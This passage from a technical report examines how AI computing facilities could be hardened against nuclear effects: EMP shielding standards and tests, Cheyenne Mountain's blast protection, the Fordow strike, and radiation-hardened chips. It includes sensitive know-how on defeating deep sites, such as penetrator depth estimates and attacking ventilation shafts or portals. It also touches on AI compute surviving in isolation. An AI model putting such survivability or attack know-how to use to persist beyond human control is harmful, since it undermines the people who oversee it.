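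A = 8.69 × (2πL / c) × √(f_c² − f²) decibels.

A pipe with a cutoff frequency of 1.5 GHz attenuates a 1 GHz signal by about 204 dB per metre, so 39 cm of pipe provides 80 dB. The same length attenuates lower frequencies more, where most of the energy of E1 lies, and approaches 107 dB at the lowest.

The tube must not contain a wire, because a wire running down the middle would turn it into a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff and would carry the pulse into the building. The Department of Defense also forbids glass or plastic linings, because they can lower the cutoff.

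Water has the same effect, which matters for accelerators because many are liquid-cooled. Water slows radio waves about ninefold, which would lower the cutoff of an 11.7 cm pipe from 1.5 GHz to about 0.17 GHz. By this formula, a water-filled pipe would have to be about 1.3 cm wide to keep the cutoff at 1.5 GHz.

If a pipe must be wider than the limit, the builder can divide it into narrow cells or enclose it in a second barrier inside the first. The metal walls of the pipework can serve as that second barrier. The pipe then needs a straight section at least five times as long as its diameter, or 1.5 metres for a 30 cm pipe, and the two barriers together must provide the full shielding. For a hall of accelerators, the outer cooling water could stay in a closed metal circuit that ends at heat exchangers inside the building. Ordinary hoses could carry separate coolant from the heat exchangers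 to the racks.

Air ducts pass through a metal honeycomb. Square cells just under 10 cm wide have a cutoff of 1.5 GHz and must be 39 cm deep. Narrower cells can be shallower, but they increase the load on the fans.

### Power and data cables

This method does not work for power lines, because the current needs a conductor to pass through the shield. The builder instead fits each wire with a surge arrester and a filter. The arrester conducts when the voltage jumps and diverts most of the surge. The filter passes the slowly alternating mains current and blocks faster changes.

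Engineers test these devices by injecting pulses on the outside and measuring what comes through. The three pulses roughly correspond to E1, E2 and E3. These are the 1998 requirements for a commercial power line:

| Test pulse | Rise time | Width at half its peak | Current injected | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | up to 20 nanoseconds | 500–550 nanoseconds | 2,500 A on one wire, 5,000 A on all wires together | no more than 10 A inside |
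| Intermediate | up to 1.5 microseconds | 3–5 milliseconds | 250 A | device undamaged and still working properly |
| Long | up to 0.2 seconds | 20–25 seconds | 1,000 A | device undamaged and still working properly |

The long pulse's 1,000 amperes is a design aim, and a current of 200 amperes also meets the minimum if it lasts long enough to deliver the same total charge. The device may include a transformer on the outer side to keep the long pulse away from the filter.

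The Department of Defense also limits how fast the current that gets through can rise, because a rapidly changing current induces voltages in nearby wires. The limit is 10 amperes per microsecond, and the 2,500-ampere test pulse rises more than 10,000 times as fast.

No more than two commercial power feeders should enter the building, although this is a design aim and not a strict limit. The last 16 metres of each feeder must run underground. Each feeder should also have a switch that disconnects it automatically when a pulse arrives, or that staff can open during an alert.

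A data hall near a city faces an additional threat, because a nuclear explosion on the ground there could send a very large surge along the power lines. The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends isolating the most critical sites from the grid if they are within 50 miles of a town of 50,000 people. One way is to put an electric motor outside the shield and a generator inside, with a non-metallic shaft connecting them through a waveguide. The grid powers the motor, but no metal power line crosses the shield.

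Data connections are simpler. Standard voice and data lines must change from copper to optical fibre outside the shield and enter on a metal-free cable. The fibre passes through a narrow metal tube that works as a waveguide below cutoff, and the builder fills the tube or caps its ends so that nobody can later push a wire through it. An AI hall already uses fibre for most of its long connections, so this requirement would change little. Any data line that has to stay copper needs a filter that lets through no more than 0.1 ampere.

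### Electricity and cooling without the grid

The Department of Defense requires each site to have enough hardened generating capacity to carry out its mission without the public grid. Generators need clean air and an exhaust, so the builder has to protect additional large openings or put the generators in a separate shielded building. The electronics that control the generators and fuel pumps also need protection.

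The National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends more than 30 days of protected power and fuel for its most demanding level of protection. A hall drawing 10 megawatts would use 7.2 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days, which would take 1.8 million litres of diesel at about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre. Command posts use much less power than halls full of accelerators, so for an AI developer, fuel is probably a bigger obstacle than the steel box.

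Almost all of the electricity a computing facility uses becomes heat, which the site has to release outdoors. The Department of Defense gives evaporative heat exchangers as an example of equipment that cannot work inside the barrier. A hall of accelerators would need many of them, and a gigawatt campus far more.

Outdoor equipment needs its own protection. Builders can run its cables through metal conduits, add surge arresters, move the sensitive control circuits indoors and set machines to restart automatically. To test the equipment, engineers measure how strongly its cables respond to a weak field, calculate the current that a real pulse would cause and multiply the result by ten to allow for uncertainty. They then inject this larger current, and the equipment must keep working.

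### Testing the hall

The first full test takes place near the end of construction, before the owner accepts the building from the contractor. Engineers place two antennas 3.05 metres apart in the open and record the signal that passes between them. They then repeat the measurement with the wall of the hall in between. The shielding effectiveness in decibels is

SE = 20 log₁₀(V_c / V_m),

where V_c is the signal in the open and V_m is the signal through the wall.

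The engineers divide the surface into panels no more than 3.05 metres square and measure each one at no fewer than 380 frequencies, from 10 kilohertz to 1 gigahertz, with the antennas in two orientations. The walls and roof of the example hall would have 320 panels and require at least 243,200 readings. The doors, pipes, vents and cable entries need further measurements.

A panel passes if no three consecutive readings across the test frequencies fall below the required curve and no more than a tenth of the readings in any tenfold range of frequency do. The contractor must repair and retest any panel that fails. During the same phase, engineers inject the test pulses into the protective devices on the power and data lines.

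Verification takes place later, after the computers are installed and running. Engineers illuminate the building with radio waves at many frequencies and measure the fields and currents inside. They then calculate the currents that a full pulse would produce, which must not exceed 0.1 ampere. They also inject pulses into the incoming lines again while the equipment is working. With the sponsor's approval, they can replace the radio illumination with a thorough survey of the shield.

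None of these tests exposes the whole building to a full-strength field. Baker reports that weak test fields gave unreliable results for unprotected systems, whose behaviour can change suddenly when a spark jumps inside. The National Research Council considered measuring the shield and injecting strong currents to be an adequate test where a closed shield lets almost nothing in.

The organisation that operates a military site decides whether an upset during verification is serious enough to count as a failure. An AI company would have to make the same judgement. It might accept a crash during a training run, since developers regularly save copies of a model's weights and can resume from the last copy. It would be less willing to accept a crash in a cooling controller if the servers could not then restart.

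### Keeping the shield intact

Servers run normally even if the shield around them has a corroded seam or a new cable enters it without protection, so the owner may not learn of the fault until a pulse arrives. *MIL-HDBK-419A*, an older Pentagon handbook, warns that protection has little value if engineers cannot easily verify and maintain it.

Water is a common threat to the shielding. Under the 1998 requirements, builders must avoid places where it can collect, keep different metals from touching and provide a way to check for roof leaks above the ceiling shield. Outside doors need protection from corrosion and blown dust because they seal through metal contacts or gaskets around the edge. Surge arresters can wear out as they absorb lightning strikes.

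An electrician can also damage the shield by drilling through the wall for a new cable, which can create a path for the pulse. The owner therefore has to review planned changes beforehand and repeat the shielding test around every new opening. This could be a regular expense for an AI developer. Replacing accelerators does not itself affect the shield, but the new chips may need more power and cooling, and therefore more cables and pipes.

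The Department of Defense calls the continuing inspections hardness surveillance. A permanent monitor, such as a large loop of wire, detects leaks, and engineers repeat the verification tests at least every seven years. The Department of Homeland Security's *Electromagnetic Pulse Shielding Mitigations* (2022) recommends inspections once a year and whenever the configuration changes.

### Civilian levels of protection

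Most organisations can tolerate a short interruption, and the National Coordinating Center for Communications sets out four levels of protection according to how long an outage they can accept:

| Level | Acceptable outage | Shielding | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | days | none specified | lightning surge protectors, spare equipment kept unplugged, a week of backup power |
| 2 | hours | none specified | surge protectors rated for EMP, optical fibre, protected backup power |
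| 3 | minutes | at least 30 dB | shielded racks, rooms or buildings, 30 days of protected power |
| 4 | seconds | at least 80 dB | the military standard, double doors, more than 30 days of power and a second source |

For levels 3 and 4, the shielding should extend to 10 GHz, ten times the limit in the military standard. The extra range is meant to protect against radio-frequency weapons that an attacker could park near a building.

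The first two levels rely on surge protectors. The center estimates that E1 would induce about 20,000 volts on cables inside an unshielded building in the worst case, and might induce 4,000 volts in a typical case. Commercial equipment withstands at least 500 volts on its data lines, so a surge protector has to reduce the typical voltage by a factor of only about four to eight. This works for one desk or one rack, but a data hall has so many cables that a shielded room may be cheaper than protecting each of them.

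*EMP/HEMP Resilience*, a set of slides on the website of the US telecoms standards body ATIS, reports that the body's latest standard recommends 40 dB of shielding. The slides call military shielding unnecessary for commercial networks, on the principle that "disruption is acceptable, damage is not". They advise companies with a limited budget to deal with the surge on cables before the field that comes through the walls. The filters they describe reduce the surge to about 10 amperes, the same as the military limit for power lines, so the main saving over a military building is in the walls.

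If the field outside were 50,000 volts per metre, a 30 dB shield would let in about 1,600 volts per metre and a 40 dB shield would let in 500. At 40 dB, most of the equipment Metatech tested would probably withstand the surge on a one-metre copper cable. But a ten-metre cable to a cooling sensor could pick up 5,000 volts, enough to crash or damage some of the equipment. A builder could replace such cables with fibre or fit surge protectors at both ends.

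An AI developer who can restart the servers might therefore manage with 40 dB of shielding and good protection on every cable. The servers would be more likely to need a restart than those in a military building, so staff or an automatic system would have to survive to restart them. An all-metal building without windows already provides about 30 dB, according to the National Coordinating Center for Communications.

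The Department of Homeland Security describes shielding for individual racks, container-sized shelters, and whole rooms or buildings. The federal emergency agency, FEMA, has used shielded container-sized shelters at 77 radio stations. Each station has two connected shelters with broadcasting equipment, a generator and supplies for the staff.

Shielded racks suit an owner with a few important servers. In a facility with thousands of racks, each would need its own door seals, power filters and cooling openings, and engineers would have to inspect them all. The department lists the national centres of cloud computing companies, which are similar to AI data centres, among the sites where shielding a whole room or building makes sense.

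### What shielding costs

Published estimates give the cost of shielding as a percentage of the cost of the whole system. The National Coordinating Center for Communications expects level 4 to add 1 to 5% to the cost of a new system, and level 3 far less than 1% at many sites. Baker, citing a 1999 report for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, gives 3 to 8% for large buildings. For a hall that cost $500 million with its equipment, 1 to 8% would be $5 million to $40 million.

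Adding a shield to an existing building costs more than planning one before construction. *Costs for Hardening against Attacks*, an unsigned extract on a shielding vendor's website, cites estimates of 10 to 20% and more than 30% of the total cost for adding protection later, compared with 3 to 4% and 5 to 10% for planning it in advance. The lower estimate in each pair comes from a talk by Radasky. He and Baker were both principal authors of the center's guidelines, so the agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

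The percentages may also not apply to AI data centres. The cost of a shield depends mainly on its area and on the number and size of its openings, while much of the cost of an AI data centre is accelerators. The same shield would therefore be a smaller percentage of the cost of a hall full of accelerators than of a hall with cheaper equipment. The large power filters, cooling pipes and hardened generators that accelerators need would raise the percentage again.

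*Addressing the Global Threat of EMP Events*, an *In Compliance* article by authors with ties to the shielding company ETS-Lindgren, describes welding on site as the slowest and most expensive construction method. Alternatives include bolt-together panels, factory-built modules and conductive concrete. Some suppliers of metal buildings can reach 40 dB of shielding with modified designs.

According to the same paper, one large company needed protection for more than 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), about five times the floor of the example hall. Outsiders cannot check the result because ETS-Lindgren keeps its customers' names confidential, but commercial shielding on the scale of a data centre appears practical. Some electricity companies have also built control centres to the military standard. The Department of Homeland Security quotes EPRI as saying that some shielded the entire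 building and others only the rooms they needed to keep the grid running.

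## Cheyenne Mountain

The United States built the Cheyenne Mountain Complex inside a granite mountain outside Colorado Springs to keep computers and their operators working through the blast, ground shock and radiation of a nuclear attack on the site. Its main user is the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian organisation that watches for missiles and aircraft.

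Planning began in January 1956, when the air defence headquarters was a concrete-block building beside a street. Its commander, General Earle Partridge, complained that a man with a bazooka in a passing car could put it out of action, according to extracts from NORAD's official history in Flashbak's *Inside NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain Combat Center, c.1966*. Digging started in June 1961 and was mostly finished a little over a year later. The builders then took until May 1964 to support a fault in the ceiling with a concrete dome, which cost about $2.7 million (Laslie, 2020, *The storied history of Cheyenne Mountain*). The centre became fully operational in April 1966.

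### How the structure handles a blast

The entrance tunnel runs 0.9 miles (1.4 km) through the mountain, from a north portal to a south portal. The doors to the complex are beside the tunnel, about a third of a mile from the north portal. A blast wave that enters one portal can therefore pass the doors and leave through the other, so the doors take less than its full force.

The two main doors are steel, about a metre thick, and weigh 25 tons each. *Airmen operate America's fortress*, an Air Force feature by Chavana, mentions a third door of 17 tons. The doors open outwards into the tunnel, so a blast wave would push them shut, according to Behar's *The Secret World of NORAD* (2018). The staff would still want to close them beforehand, which takes up to 20 seconds with hydraulics and 40 seconds by hand, according to Lee's *Blast Doors*, an official photo caption. The doors normally stand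 open, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that they had last slammed shut on 11 September 2001. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves ample time to close them if the warning system works.

Air, water, fuel and sewage also have to cross the barrier. The best public description of these parts, from 2005, is in *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*, on the website of the C&E Museum, a Canadian military communications museum. Each line passes through a blast valve set in a reinforced concrete bulkhead. Sensors at both portals detect the rise in pressure and trigger the valves. A strong blast wave travels several times as fast as sound and could cover a third of a mile in under a second, so the valves have to close almost at once.

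Doors cannot stop the shock that travels through the rock, so the 15 steel buildings stand on more than 1,300 steel springs, each weighing about 1,000 pounds (450 kg). The buildings, most of them three storeys high, do not touch the walls or roof of the cavern. When the rock jerks, the springs compress and stretch, and the building above moves later and more gently. Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain* (1998) reports that the springs can cut a shock of 13 g, or 13 times the acceleration of gravity, to 1 g.

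The buildings can move 12 inches (30 cm) in any direction. For a mass oscillating on springs, the peak acceleration a, the frequency f and the greatest displacement x are related by

a = (2πf)² x.

Setting a to 1 g and x to 0.305 metres gives a rough estimate for f of about 0.9 cycles a second. Springs this soft pass on slow swaying but filter out the faster shaking that breaks solder joints and circuit boards.

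Hydraulic dampers, like the shock absorbers of a car, keep the buildings from bouncing on their springs. Flexible vestibules connect the buildings. Pipes and cables between the buildings and the rock must also be able to move, or the first large swing would tear them. *Beyond the Blast Doors*, Roughton's official feature for the site's fiftieth anniversary, puts the gap between the buildings and the rock at 18 inches, which leaves 6 inches to spare. About 110,000 steel bolts, up to 36 feet long, hold the surrounding rock together so that the shock does not bring the ceiling down on the roofs.

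In the early years the staff also tied the computers to the floor to stop them tipping over. They gave this up when desktop computers arrived.

### Power, water and heat

Colorado Springs normally supplies the electricity. If that supply fails, about 1,500 batteries take over until six diesel generators are running. The Air Force keeps secret how many minutes the batteries can last. The usual figure for the generators is 1,750 kilowatts each, as in the 2005 description, and two Air Force sources support it. Chavana gives more than 1,700 kilowatts, and Breeden, in *CMAFS mechanic*, a photo caption from 2013, describes six engines of 2,807 horsepower. Each engine therefore produces 2,090 kilowatts of mechanical power, enough to drive a 1,750-kilowatt generator with some margin. Together, the six generators would produce 10.5 megawatts, about a hundredth of what a gigawatt AI campus uses.

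NORAD planned for 30 days with the complex sealed, taking in nothing except filtered air. The complex originally stored 350,000 gallons of diesel. By 2018 it stored about 500,000 gallons (1.9 million litres), according to Behar. At 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, that amount would run all six generators at full output for 30 days, or longer at a lower load.

Cooling may limit the site's computers more than fuel does. In 1998 the site had 2,250 tons of air-conditioning capacity (one ton removes heat at about 3.5 kilowatts), enough to remove about 7.9 megawatts of heat from the buildings. That much heat would warm the 4.1 million gallons held by the original industrial reservoirs by 20°C in about two days. A spring inside the mountain yields about 140,000 gallons a day, which at the same temperature rise would carry away only about half a megawatt. To run at full load for a month, the site would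 therefore have to release most of its heat outside, through openings that an attacker could block.

The heat load in 1998 was evidently modest. The complex had no furnaces, and heat from its computers, machinery and roughly 1,500 staff kept the buildings at about 21°C, although the surrounding rock was at 10 to 13°C. The engineers had to slow the fans as desktop computers replaced mainframes.

### How large an explosion it could withstand

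Official sources describe the design strength only in general terms. The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Infrastructure* (2007) states that the Pentagon built the complex to withstand a "multimegaton-yield-weapon strike". NORAD's original requirement was a near-100% probability of continuing to function against multi-megaton weapons. Neither gives a distance from the explosion or a pressure at the doors, so the yield gives little indication of how strong a blast the complex was designed to withstand.

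More precise figures circulate online. *Cheyenne Mountain Complex*, an unsigned web page, gives a 30-megaton blast at 1.2 miles, and Military Wiki gives an overpressure of 600 psi at the mountain's surface. Behar mentions a 30-kiloton blast, a thousandth of the 30-megaton figure. GAO and the NORAD history confirm none of these figures.

A formula that the engineers Newmark and Hansen published in 1961 makes it possible to compare them. For an explosion on the ground, the peak overpressure is roughly

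p = 6784 W/R³ + 93 √(W/R³),

where p is in bars (one bar is 14.5 psi), W is the yield in tonnes of TNT and R is the distance in metres. Thirty megatons at 1.2 miles (1,930 metres) gives about 34 bars, or 500 psi, which is close to the 600 psi on Military Wiki. The two numbers may well share an origin. A 1-megaton weapon would produce 600 psi at about 580 metres, and a 30-kiloton weapon at about 180 metres, so even Behar's figure could describe the same doors with a much closer explosion.

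If the 600 psi figure is right, the doors can withstand a pressure that would put about 750 tonnes of force on an ordinary house door. But a modern long-range missile can usually land within a few hundred metres of its target, and at that range a warhead approaching a megaton would produce more than 600 psi.

### From the first warning computers to today's

In late 1963 the Pentagon's head of research worried that NORAD was planning too many computers for the mountain, with overlapping tasks. NORAD/CONAD (1965), a declassified official history, describes the six-volume study that followed and a new office to control all the programs. In 1965 technicians installed 15 operators' consoles and two Philco 212s, which were large computers for the time. A third was due in January 1966. NORAD had asked for its main computers in pairs, presumably so that one could take over if the other failed.

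Cheyenne Mountain's physical protection did not prevent false warnings. In November 1979 a test scenario of a missile attack entered the live warning system, and NORAD took about eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip sent false warnings to other command centres.

By 1998 the complex housed more than 450 PCs, 40 high-end workstations and 50 mainframes. The Air Force planned to spend over $700 million modernising the attack-warning systems between 2000 and 2006. But in July 2006 NORAD's commander announced that the main command centre would move to the headquarters building at nearby Peterson Air Force Base. Officials considered a missile attack unlikely, and exercises had shown the drawbacks of running operations from two places.

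The core computers stayed when the staff moved, because an internal study had found it too expensive to duplicate the mountain's capabilities at Peterson. They processed the warning data underground and sent the results to the new centre. GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2008) gives the Pentagon's ten-year cost estimates as $72 million for this arrangement and $137 million for a second set of systems at Peterson. Behar found the computers still in the mountain in 2018, linked to Peterson by optical fibre. NORAD planned to be able to return the underground command centre to full operation within about an hour, given adequate warning.

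In 2015 Raytheon won a $700 million contract. Defense One's *Pentagon Moves More Communications Gear into Cheyenne Mountain* reported that it was for installing new equipment, but the Pentagon announcement quoted in the article describes services and products to sustain the missile-warning system. The contract's value is therefore a poor measure of how much computing hardware was moved underground.

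Newell's *PEO Digital sharpens picture for Cheyenne Mountain Complex* describes software that Raytheon built in ten months for $3.2 million and the Air Force put into service in June 2018. The software has about three million lines of code and lets the mountain's computers read and display all the warning messages they receive. Aandal's *Modernizing Infrastructure in Cheyenne Mountain* reports that a military team installed more than 3,000 feet (900 metres) of backup fibre. The fibre kept snapping at first because the compressed air that pushed it through its tube was too hot.

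Different companies have held the contract to run and maintain the warning systems. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an order of June 2020 whose maximum value grew from $605 million to $834 million. *Amentum Books $572M NORAD Cheyenne Mountain Support Contract* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Amentum won the successor in September 2026 for $572 million, and that it runs to September 2033. Amentum will do the work at Peterson, another sign that the mountain is one part of the network the money pays for.

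All these systems collect, compare and display sensor reports. The mountain's computing history shows no sign of the dense racks of accelerators that AI models need, but about a dozen other agencies use space there, and some of their work is secret.

### Protection against the pulse

Admiral William Gortney, then NORAD's commander, said communications equipment was being moved back into the mountain in 2015 because of the threat of electromagnetic pulse. He said the way the site was built made it EMP-hardened, but added, "It wasn't really designed to be that way". Steve Rose, deputy director of the unit that runs the complex, told Roughton that the original design did take the pulse into account, as one of the effects of a nuclear explosion.

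The dates help to reconcile Rose's and Gortney's accounts. Engineers knew in the 1950s that a nearby explosion produces a pulse, but digging began a year before Starfish Prime. Longmire did not explain the high-altitude pulse until 1964, and the military shielding standard came decades later. Rose is probably right that the designers considered a pulse, and Gortney is right if he meant that they did not design for today's high-altitude threat.

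The buildings' outer shells could make a good shield against electromagnetic pulse because they are continuously welded steel three-eighths of an inch (9.5 mm) thick, which is more than the civilian guidelines recommend. According to the 2005 description, the metal walls and tunnels weaken the pulse. Rose also credits the granite, although power cables can carry a surge past it. How well the shells work depends on their points of entry and on whether the flexible vestibules keep a continuous metal connection.

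Rose called the site the "number one rated EMP protected facility", but Roughton's article does not specify who gave the rating, what test was used or any figure in decibels. The official descriptions of the complex do not report that it passed the military standard either. The Pentagon may well have tested the shielding and kept the results secret. The public evidence supports calling the complex hardened by design against blast and shock, and probably well protected against EMP.

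The mountain protects only what is inside it. In 2007 Sandia National Laboratories was studying the cost of hardening the terminals at Peterson Air Force Base that would display the warning data.

### What would defeat it

The chambers lie about 2,000 feet (610 metres) below the surface. By the Pentagon's rule of thumb, that is probably deep enough to survive a 1-megaton surface explosion.

An earth-penetrating warhead might reach the chambers. The National Academies concluded in *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) that an explosion a few metres down sends as much shock into the ground as one 15 to 25 times larger on the surface. The depth of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so burying the warhead increases that depth about 2.5 to 2.9 times. If a 1-megaton surface explosion reaches 250 metres, the same warhead buried would reach 620 to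 730 metres, slightly deeper than the chambers. The depth depends on the rock and the strength of the chambers, and the warhead would also have to survive hitting granite at high speed. Several warheads on the same spot would do more damage than one.

US planners proposed a deeper site in the 1960s, the Deep Underground Command Center, but the United States never built it. According to Atomic Skies (2012), a blog on nuclear history, the center would have been 3,500 feet (1,070 metres) under Washington and was meant to survive several direct hits from 300-megaton weapons.

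Improved missile accuracy reduced Cheyenne Mountain's chances of surviving an attack more than higher yields did. In the Denver Post article *Does the Cold War Bunker Inside Colorado's Cheyenne Mountain Have a Modern-Day Military Use?* (2025), Richard Marsh, NORAD's deputy command historian, says strategists recognised by the late 1960s that accurate Soviet missiles would reduce the site's protection. Bruce McClintock of RAND says in the same article that the military was willing to mothball the site partly because it would not survive a nuclear strike, given the accuracy and yield of modern weapons. Neither says whether the chambers themselves would collapse.

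An attacker might be able to disable the complex without collapsing it, because explosions at both portals could bury the doors and cut off the air that the diesel engines need. The links to the outside are even weaker. In the 1960s NORAD built two microwave antennas into the mountainside with 60 tons of reinforcing steel to resist blast, but an antenna has to face the open air to work. Cables also run for miles beyond the rock to less protected bases and sensors. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that attacks had hit key radars during the 2026 war with Iran, according to Novelly (2026), in *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'*. A warning centre has little to process without sensors, but a computer that did not need outside data could keep working in a cut-off mountain for as long as its fuel, air and cooling lasted.

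### The strike on Fordow

The best recent evidence on attacks against deep sites comes from Fordow, an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Outside analysts usually put its halls 80 to 90 metres below the surface, about a seventh as deep as the Cheyenne Mountain complex. On 22 June 2025, American bombers dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs on it. Each weighs about 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes) and carries a conventional explosive in a heavy steel case designed to penetrate rock and concrete.

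The attackers aimed at two ventilation shafts rather than trying to dig through the whole mountain, according to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Iran had capped the shafts with concrete shortly before the raid. The first bomb at each shaft was meant to break the cap, and the next ones were meant to fall down the opening and explode below, spreading the blast through the tunnels. Caine said that officers had studied the site for more than 15 years to plan such an attack.

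Officials disagreed about how much the bombs had destroyed. An early US intelligence assessment leaked to the press suggested that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by months, while the director of the CIA spoke of severe damage. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, judged within days that the centrifuges were no longer working, although no inspectors had entered the halls. He reasoned that centrifuges spin so fast that strong vibration wrecks them.

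Servers on springs would tolerate far more vibration than centrifuges, and Cheyenne Mountain has blast valves in its air lines. It is also deeper, beyond the reach of conventional bombs of this kind, which fits the National Academies' conclusion that only nuclear weapons can threaten many of the most important deep sites. But every underground computing site needs air or cooling lines, and the raid suggests that an attacker who knows where they are can bypass much of the rock.

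### Doubts in Congress

Some members of Congress question whether the complex is still worth its cost. Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to the Denver Post in 2025 about spending on "systems and facilities that do not match the threats that we are facing". The bases at Peterson and Buckley perform the same missions more cheaply, and only skeleton crews from NORAD and the US Northern Command work in the mountain.

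Supporters answer that those bases are exposed to missiles and drones. McClintock doubts that a mountain would survive a nuclear strike, but he thinks it would survive drone attacks, and he wants several backups. This is a good reason to keep the site for use in a limited war, but a weaker reason to keep it for the full-scale nuclear war the United States built it for.

The Cheyenne Mountain complex cost $142 million to build in the 1960s, about $1 billion in 2018 money, but Route Fifty cites a 1990s GAO estimate of $18 billion to replace it. The gap may mean that the figures cover different things. On either figure, a government would spend less installing new computers in an existing bunker than excavating another.

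### Deep command posts elsewhere

The closest American counterpart is Raven Rock, in Pennsylvania near the Maryland border. It has operated since 1953, and the United States acknowledges it as a backup for the Pentagon. Its blast rating and current computing equipment are not public.

Russia has two large sites in the Urals, Kosvinsky and Yamantau. Most of the published detail about them comes from American officials and researchers. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, described Kosvinsky as Russia's equivalent of Cheyenne Mountain, able to send very low-frequency radio signals through the granite to the nuclear forces. Satellite images and press reports confirm decades of digging at Yamantau, but its role as a command post is less well documented. Russian officials have given varying explanations for the site, including a mine and a food store.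 Blair believed it was a wartime shelter for the political leadership, with rather fragile communications. Yamantau's computing equipment is unknown.

China showed its joint battle command centre on state television in 2016, when Xi Jinping visited in uniform. Foreign analysts place it in or under the Western Hills of Beijing. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2025 that satellite images showed a huge military building site southwest of the city, and that US intelligence officials expected it to contain bunkers to protect the leadership in a nuclear war. The construction is visible in the images, but the site's purpose, its depth and the presence of any computers are inferred.

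## Radiation-hardened processors

The granite over Cheyenne Mountain's computers shields them from nearly all radiation. Satellites and missiles cannot carry that much shielding, so their builders use radiation-hardened chips, which keep working through radiation that would upset or destroy a commercial chip. These chips are thousands of times slower than AI accelerators, so an AI that had to rely on them would have very little computing power. Whether an AI would need them depends on how much radiation ordinary accelerators can withstand. The best evidence on this comes from companies that want to put data centres in orbit.

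### How radiation harms a chip

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey of orbital computing, distinguishes radiation faults that happen in an instant from those that build up over years. The gradual faults come mainly from accumulated dose. In each transistor, a thin insulating layer separates the silicon from the gate, the electrode that turns the transistor on and off. Radiation frees electrons in the insulation, and the positive charges they leave behind can stay trapped there. The transistor then switches at the wrong voltage or leaks current when it is off. Makers of hardened chips change the manufacturing process so that the insulation traps less charge, and arrange the transistors to close off leakage paths. Commercial chips have gained some of this protection by accident, because charge escapes easily from the very thin layers under modern gates.

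Neutron damage to the crystal is also lasting. Duplicate circuits help little because the neutrons damage all the copies, so designers choose components that tolerate an imperfect crystal. The transistors in modern processors are fairly tolerant, while solar cells and some lasers and power-supply parts are more sensitive.

A single fast proton or heavier nucleus can cause an upset by leaving a dense trail of freed charge across a memory cell, which flips the bit. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits beside the data. With r check bits, it can locate one wrong bit among m bits of data if

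2^r ≥ m + r + 1.

Correcting a single-bit error in 64 bits of data requires seven check bits, and an eighth lets the memory detect a second error. The computer also has to scrub its memory, which means regularly rereading it and correcting any errors. Otherwise a second error may occur in the same word before the computer has fixed the first.

These codes protect stored data but not a calculation in progress. To protect calculations, designers can build three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. If each copy errs independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For example, if each copy errs once in 10,000 calculations, the majority is wrong about three times in 100 million. This design requires more than three times the circuitry of a single copy.

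A particle can also cause latch-up, which is more dangerous. The layers of an ordinary chip form an unintended switch between the power supply and ground. Once a particle turns this switch on, current flows until something cuts the power or the chip burns out. An insulating layer beneath the transistors can block this current path. If a chip lacks this layer, a monitor can detect a sudden rise in current and switch the chip off and on again.

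All these faults occur in space as well as in a nuclear war, but the prompt gamma flash of a nuclear explosion has no natural equivalent. It frees charge throughout the chip at the same moment. The resulting current per unit volume of silicon is roughly

J = q g D,

where q is the charge of an electron (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs), g is the number of electrons that one rad frees in a cubic centimetre of silicon (about 4 × 10¹³) and D is the dose rate in rad per second. Suppose 20 rad arrives in 20 nanoseconds. That is too little to make a person ill, but the dose rate is a billion rad per second and J is about 6,400 amperes per cubic centimetre. In a large accelerator with an area of 8 square centimetres and a sensitive layer 10 micrometres deep, the surge would be about 50 amperes.

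Such a chip normally draws hundreds of amperes, so the heat from the surge might not destroy it. But the current would appear in millions of circuits that should be blocking it. Error-correcting codes cannot repair that many simultaneous errors, and majority voting fails when all three copies are wrong at once. The flash can also trigger latch-up. Designers usually add a small radiation detector that shuts the circuit down and restarts it from protected memory after the flash has passed.

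Slides on space electronics from BAE Systems (2001) list accumulated dose and prompt dose as separate problems. A chip can be highly resistant to one and have no protection against the other.

### Three hardened processors

The defence company BAE Systems makes the RAD750, a hardened version of IBM's 1990s desktop processor, the PowerPC 750. It first flew in 2005, on missions including the Deep Impact comet probe and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. According to BAE Systems (2025), the "rad-tolerant" version, which is cheaper to protect, runs at up to 132 MHz and withstands 200,000 rad. The *RAD750 Component datasheet* lists the fully hardened version at 200 MHz and a million rad. Both versions are immune to latch-up and suffer fewer than 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per bit per day in a harsh high orbit. At that rate, a megabyte of memory would have about one error in two years.

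The RAD750's successor, the RAD5545, has four processor cores and comes on a circuit board that dissipates 35 watts. BAE Systems (2025) rates the board at 100,000 rad and one upset in a thousand days. This dose rating is a tenth of the fully hardened RAD750's, but still far more than any crew could survive.

NASA and the chip company Microchip are developing the High-Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) processor, with a design goal of up to 100 times the computing capacity of current spaceflight computers. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began radiation, temperature and shock tests in February 2026, and early results indicated 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use, according to NASA JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026). In May the tests still had several months to run.

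The table compares them with Trillium, a TPU that Google has offered since 2024 and has tested with radiation. Nvidia's newest accelerators are several times faster than Trillium.

| Processor | Clock | Operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Total dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD750, fully hardened | 200 MHz | over 400 million | – | 1,000,000 rad |
| RAD5545 | 466 MHz | 5.6 billion, or 3.7 billion on decimal numbers | 12.75 gigabytes per second | 100,000 rad |
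| HPSC | – | roughly 200 billion | – | – |
| Google Trillium TPU | – | about 918 trillion | about 1,600 gigabytes per second | memory irregular from 2,000 rad, the rest working at 15,000 |

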